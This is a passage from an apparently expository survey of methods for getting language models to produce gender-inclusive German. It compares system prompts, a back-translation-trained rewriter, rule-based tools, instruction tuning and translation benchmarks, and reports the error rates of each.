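The case errors are the more worrying result for German. Even the best version chose the wrong form of "xe" more than half the time. An English neopronoun has only a few forms, but a German one changes across four cases, its possessive takes further endings, and a system such as De-e also adds new articles and nouns. Editing a model along a single direction could make neopronouns more frequent, but it seems unlikely to supply all of these forms.

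Teaching a model inclusive German forms will probably require text that contains them. The DeZIM Institut's *Developing a Language Model for Analyzing German-Language Tweets* describes a project to train a BERT model from scratch on two billion tweets from 2018 to 2023, partly to study inclusive language. These tweets should contain many gender stars and colons, but may still have few examples of the pronoun "xiem". No published study appears to have tried to teach or strengthen inclusive German forms with a targeted weight edit.

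## Getting models to write gender-inclusive German

To get "Lehrkraft" instead of "Lehrer" (teacher) in a model's output, a user can ask for inclusive wording, a second program can rewrite the finished text, or a developer can train the model on inclusive examples. None of these methods requires editing the model's weights directly. They mainly change the words used for people and may leave stereotypes unchanged.

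### Asking for inclusive wording

A system prompt is a standing instruction that a chat model's operator places before the user's messages. Schmidt and Hess developed GenScore-DE in *Tackling the Generic Masculine* (2026) to test how well such instructions work in German. Its 150 prompts cover 50 situations, ten in each of five categories: work, professional roles, people's characteristics, everyday life, and prompts that give the model a role, such as "You are a student". Each situation has a masculine, a feminine and a neutral version. In English, the three versions of a prompt would ask for the daily tasks of an actor, an actress and a performer.

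A second model, Llama 3.3 70B, labels each answer masculine, feminine, neutral or mixed. "Lehrkraft" counts as neutral, while star forms and pair forms count as mixed. Schmidt and Hess calculate two scores from these labels. The gender neutrality score is the share of answers with neutral or inclusive wording, and the gender prompt match is the share whose label matches the version of the prompt.

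In one run reported as an example, the system prompt for Mistral 7B contained instructions to avoid the generic masculine, to prefer participles such as "Mitarbeitende" (employees), and to use as many female first names as male ones.

| | Without system prompt | With system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gender neutrality score | 12% | 42% |
| Gender prompt match | 47% | 24% |

The instruction raised the number of neutral answers from about 18 to 63. But the other 87 still had masculine or feminine wording, so a single instruction was far from enough for this small model.

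Schmidt and Hess expected the prompt match to fall, because a model that writes neutrally departs from prompts with gendered wording. The fall is hard to judge because avoiding the masculine after a prompt about a "Schauspieler" (actor) may be what the operator wants, but a neutral answer to a prompt about a "Schauspielerin" (actress) drops a gender that the user stated. A model that always wrote neutrally would match only the 50 neutral prompts, or 33 percent. A mixed answer never matches, because no prompt has a mixed version.

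The neutrality score counts neutral nouns and star forms together. Schmidt and Hess acknowledge that the two differ in theory, but argue that both reduce the use of the masculine as the default. The combined score is reasonable for measuring how often a model avoids the generic masculine, but not enough for choosing a system prompt. An office that may not use special characters can write "Lehrkräfte" but not "Lehrer\*innen", and a score of 42 percent could come from either. Pair forms apparently raise the score too, since the judge gives them the same label as star forms, although they name only women and men. Reporting each form separately would solve the problem.

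The judge gave 99 percent of the answers the same label when it repeated the task, so it is consistent, but it could be repeating its mistakes. Schmidt and Hess also checked the results for plausibility by hand but give no error rate. The test does not count grammatical errors or look for implicit stereotypes.

For an organisation, the main advantage of a system prompt is being able to switch from participles to colons, or give different departments different instructions, without retraining the model.

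### Training a rewriter on translated text

A rewriter is a separate model that changes only the words that refer to people in a finished text. It works whether a person or another model wrote the text. Training one requires many pairs of sentences, each with a generic masculine version and an inclusive version, and no large German collection of such pairs existed.

Amrhein, Schottmann and colleagues solved this in *Exploiting Biased Models to De-bias Text* by starting from the inclusive side:

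1. They searched a large collection of web text for German sentences with star forms, pair forms and similar wording.
2. They had one translation model translate these into English and another translate them back. English "student" doesn't show gender, so "Schüler\*in" usually came back as "Schüler".
3. They put the returned noun into the original sentence, so that the two versions differed only in the words for people.
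4. They trained the rewriter to turn the masculine version into the inclusive one.

The method uses a bias in the translation models, which turned about 90 percent of the inclusive forms in a sample of 100 sentences into generic masculines. The third step matters because translation also changes other words. For example, it changed the first word and the word order of "Denn jede Begegnung mit einem\*r Schüler\*in ist anders" (because every encounter with a student is different). Without the third step, the rewriter would have learned to make such changes too.

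Translation mistakes end up in the rewriter's input, while the text it learns to produce was written by people. A rule-based program that adds gender stars to ordinary text would put its own mistakes into the examples the rewriter imitates.

This gave 8.8 million sentence pairs, but few had singular nouns. Amrhein and colleagues therefore had GerPT-2 continue openings such as "Ein\*e Leiter\*in" (a manager), which produced several million more sentences with inclusive forms.

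### How the rewriter compares with rules

The main competitor was a 2022 rule-based program by Diesner-Mayer and Seidel. It uses a word database to identify nouns for people and supply their inflected forms, and another tool to recognise names. Grammatical analysis links articles and adjectives to their nouns, and coreference analysis links pronouns to the people they refer to.

Amrhein and colleagues tested both on German newspaper sentences from the 1990s, 1,200 with gendered nouns and 300 without. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of words that must be changed, added or deleted to reach the correct version, divided by the number of words in that version. A lower rate is better.

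| Nouns in the sentence | Unchanged text | Rule-based program | Rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | 19.1% | 7.8% | 13.3% |
| Feminine | 22.1% | 22.2% | 13.0% |
| Plural | 16.0% | 10.4% | 4.7% |
| Singular | 24.1% | 18.6% | 19.7% |
| All | 20.6% | 15.0% | 13.2% |

The rewriter does better overall, but only because the rule-based program does not cover feminine nouns. The rule-based program makes far fewer errors with masculine nouns, so on this test it is the better tool for someone who only wants to replace the generic masculine.

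The test also accepts a gender star in nouns that refer to particular women and men. Amrhein and colleagues defend this on the grounds that the input may already have the wrong gender, for example if it was translated from a language whose pronouns do not show gender. In a reliable text about a female doctor, however, changing "Ärztin" to "Ärzt\*in" removes the information that she is a woman.

The two lower error rates for plurals fit German grammar, since plural articles and adjectives do not change with gender. For singular nouns, the rewriter only reduces the error rate from 24.1 to 19.7 percent. English is much easier to rewrite. An English rewriter that the same researchers trained in reverse, using rules instead of translation, had error rates of at most 0.43 percent.

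The rewriter's sample texts contain several kinds of error:

| Output | Problem |
|---|---|
| "Kandidaten" (candidates) | It left the noun unchanged, although it added stars to others in the same paragraph |
| "der nächste Spieler\*innen" (the next player) | The article is singular and the noun plural |
| "einer 23-jährigen Besucher\*in" (a 23-year-old visitor) | The article is feminine only, and the original described a particular woman |
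| "Ihren Arzt" (your doctor) | It left the generic masculine unchanged |

The rule-based program has different weaknesses. It can change "Strassenbauarbeiter" (road construction workers), where the word for a person comes last, but not "Arbeitergesetz" (workers' law), where it comes first. It also misses nouns that are not in its database, and an error in one of its tools affects all the later steps. For a word such as "Leiter", which can mean "manager" or "ladder", the program has to work out whether the sentence is about a person. The rewriter has an advantage here because its training pairs contain that information, since "Leiter\*in" never means a ladder.

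Amrhein and colleagues also asked 294 volunteers to rate how gender-fair six paragraphs were on a scale from 1 to 5. The originals averaged 1.8, the rewritten texts 2.9 and hand-edited versions 4.0. When given the statement that they would prefer an error-free text with the generic masculine to an inclusive text with errors, 68 percent disagreed. The researchers recruited the volunteers through groups that campaign against gender discrimination, so the result applies to likely users of such a tool. A public authority writing to everyone would have to weigh the errors differently.

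### One sentence, three methods

Take "Der neue Lehrer muss seine Schüler kennen" (the new teacher has to know his students), from a text about teachers in general. A correct version with stars is "Der\*die neue Lehrer\*in muss seine\*ihre Schüler\*innen kennen". The outputs below are invented to illustrate a likely error in each method:

| Method | Illustrative output | Error |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt asking for neutral nouns | Die neue Lehrkraft muss ihre Schüler kennen. | "Schüler" is still a generic masculine |
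| Rewriter | Der neue Lehrer\*in muss seine Schüler\*innen kennen. | "Der" and "seine" are still masculine |
| Rule-based program | Der\*die neue Lehrer\*in muss seine Schüler\*innen kennen. | The program has not linked "seine" to the teacher |

The "ihre" in the first output is correct, since it agrees with "Lehrkraft".

The methods also differ in how easily a user can choose another form. A user can ask for it in a prompt. A rule-based program needs a new set of output forms, but its developer can see which step caused an error and correct it. The rewriter produces the form it was trained on. A simple search-and-replace can change its stars to colons, but changing "Lehrer\*in" to "Lehrkraft" would require new training pairs. Amrhein and colleagues left neutral wording out of their study, though they believe the method could cover it.

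INCLUSIFY, another German tool from 2022, marks generic masculines and suggests alternatives but leaves each decision to the writer. This is slower than automatic rewriting but lets a writer keep "Lehrer" for a particular man. Piergentili's doctoral thesis on neutral rewriting, which included work with an Italian e-learning company, also recommends user control, along with explanations and compatibility with the programs writers already use.

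### Training the model itself

A developer can also make inclusive wording the default through instruction tuning, which trains a model further on instructions paired with good answers. Polish is the nearest case to German, as it also has masculine, feminine and neuter nouns and marks gender on adjectives and some verb forms.

*Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning* (2025) sets out which Polish translations are acceptable when the English gives few clues about gender. Pair forms are acceptable, as are single masculine or feminine forms that fit the context, but generic masculines and translations that contradict known facts are not. In one example, a university rector gives awards to the best students, and the approved translation uses a pair form for the students and the feminine "Rektorka" for the rector.

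The example shows how much a German training set would have to specify. The students' gender is open, but the rector is a particular person whose gender the English sentence does not give. The Polish version also needs masculine and feminine forms of the verb. German verbs do not change with gender, but a developer would still have to choose between pair forms, gender stars and neutral nouns, and the model would learn that choice. Anyone with a different house style would have to override it with a prompt.

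There appears to be no published German study that instruction-tunes a chat model for inclusive wording. The closest result comes from the rewriter project, where Amrhein and colleagues needed more sentences with feminine nouns. They took existing translations with pair forms such as "Schülerinnen und Schüler" and split each into a feminine and a masculine version. They then trained the English-to-German model further, with a tag before each English sentence to show which version to produce.

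| Translation model | Masculine forms in its output |
|---|---|
| Original | 90% |
| After training, with masculine tag | 94% |
| After training, with feminine tag | 36% |

Each figure comes from a manual check of 100 sentences. The extra training made the choice of gender controllable, but not reliably. A developer could try the same approach with tags for neutral nouns and star forms, which would make the form selectable again. The singular would be harder because articles and adjectives would also have to change, whereas Amrhein and colleagues could split plural pairs with a simple replacement.

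### Translating when the source leaves gender open

Translation from English tests whether a model writes neutrally only when it should. The word "pensioners" doesn't indicate anyone's gender, but a sentence about "the Commissioner" does if it goes on to use "he". *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) builds such a test from speeches in the European Parliament. For German and three other languages, the test has 750 sentences that state a person's gender and 750 that leave it open.

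Professional translators wrote the neutral versions. For "Die Rentner" (the pensioners), three of them suggested "Die Menschen in Rente" (people in retirement), "Die Personen im Ruhestand" (persons in retirement) and "Pensionierte Menschen" (pensioned people). Three translators given the same sample of sentences all chose the same German wording in only 9.3 percent of cases. A computer therefore cannot check a neutral translation by comparing it with one correct answer.

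The researchers tested five open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters. Each model first had to label the English sentence as gendered or neutral, then translate it accordingly. All prompts contained four examples. Some also contained guidelines that recommended neutral nouns and rephrasing but ruled out pair forms and newly invented endings.

The models labelled sentences accurately, with F1 scores for German, averaged over the two labels, ranging from 0.87 to 0.94. They also translated most gendered sentences correctly. But when a sentence left gender open, they often chose the label "neutral" and then wrote gendered German. In many combinations of model and language, fewer than half of the translations matched that label. Qwen 2.5 72B and Phi 4 (14 billion weights) did better than this in German.

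Models were most accurate on sentences that leave gender open when the prompt included both the guidelines and an instruction to act as a specialist in gender-neutral language, and least accurate when it included neither. Without these additions, Llama 3.3 70B did no better than the small models.

Savoldi and colleagues then estimated how much each part of the prompt contributed to Qwen's output. The task description mattered most for the label, while the guidelines and the neutral example translations were more important for the translation. The label contributed about equally whether the translation turned out neutral or gendered. A model therefore needs examples of good neutral wording in German as well as an instruction to decide first whether gender is open.

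These results depend on another model, GPT-4o, as judge, which agreed with human annotators on 89 percent of the German translations they checked. A translation counted as neutral only if every reference to a person was neutral. The test also counts pair forms as failures, so it measures only one kind of inclusive German.

*Reasoning About Gender* (Di Natale, Schlutter and colleagues, 2026) compared how two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, translated 272 Italian sentences from legal and administrative texts into German. The researchers asked for wording that includes non-binary people, so neutral nouns and star forms counted as successes and pair forms did not. In each sentence, they examined how the model translated one chosen word for a person.

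| Result for the chosen word | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral or star form, all sentences | 50.7% | 74.6% |
| Same, where the Italian used a pair form | 44.3% | 67.1% |
| Same, where the Italian was already neutral or non-binary | 57.6% | 82.6% |
| One gender only, or contradictory forms | 22.4% | 10.3% |

Reasoning helped most where Italian and German differ. The Italian "insegnante" (teacher) can refer to a woman or a man, but the obvious German translation is the masculine "Lehrer". R1 more often looked for an alternative such as "Lehrkraft". Both models also tended to copy pair forms from the source. Because the Italian wording already reflected a particular approach to gender, the percentages do not apply to English sentences such as "The doctor is here".

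About one in seven sentences in which R1 had translated the chosen word as requested contained gendered wording elsewhere. By that count, roughly 64 percent of all its sentences were consistently neutral or non-binary. Di Natale and colleagues used a strict standard, however. They counted "man" (one) and "wer" (who) as masculine, as well as compounds such as "Bürgerservice" (citizens' service), which many guidelines would accept.

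The two models made some of the same grammatical errors as the rewriter. R1 wrote "Die Kandidat:in" (the candidate), with a feminine article, instead of "Der:die Kandidat:in". One translation used "die Studierende", which means a female student, for a student of either gender. R1 also turned the Italian "tutt\*" (everyone) into "All\*". In Italian, the star replaces the ending, but in German it goes before the feminine ending.

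Automatic judges often miss such errors. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 each disagreed with the human labels in 12 percent of sentences, but of the two dozen sentences with contradictory forms, GPT-4.1 mislabelled 91 percent and GPT-5.1 78 percent. A high score from a judge model therefore does not show that the German is correct, and an organisation that uses stars needs a separate check of articles and endings.

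### Why inclusive wording and stereotypes can come apart

When a model writes about a group of people, it chooses a form for the group and may also decide which person is a woman or a man. Changing one of these choices need not change the other, as two invented sentences show:

| Illustrative sentence | Wording | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| Unsere Fachkräfte stellen sich vor: Anna betreut die Kinder, Thomas repariert die Server. | Neutral | Present |
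| Unsere Mitarbeiter stellen sich vor: Thomas betreut die Kinder, Anna repariert die Server. | Generic masculine | Reversed |

Both sentences describe staff, one of whom looks after the children while the other repairs the servers. The first uses a neutral noun and one name of each gender, as required by the system prompt that Schmidt and Hess tested, but the woman still does the childcare and the man the technical work. One sentence is not enough to judge a model, but if a model regularly assigned jobs this way, its neutrality score would not reflect it.

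A rewriter could change "Mitarbeiter" to "Mitarbeiter\*innen", but it would leave the same pattern in place because it isn't trained to swap Anna and Thomas. The new wording may still influence text that a model writes afterwards, but in *Adapting Psycholinguistic Research for LLMs* this effect was too weak to remove the male default.

Conversely, debiasing a model may not make it write gender-inclusive German. Suppose an edit makes a model equally likely to invent a female or a male engineer. When the model writes about engineers in general, it may still be more likely to use the masculine plural "Ingenieure" than "Ingenieur\*innen", because "Ingenieure" is the usual form in its training text and the edit changed only the balance between women and men.

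The same applies to translation. 2DAMA reduced the gap between stereotypical and unexpected job titles, but "Arzt" and "Ärztin" both state a gender. A model that translated "the doctor" as each half the time would show no stereotype on average, but it would still add a gender wherever the English left it open. Only a form such as "ärztliche Fachperson" or "Ärzt\*in" avoids that.
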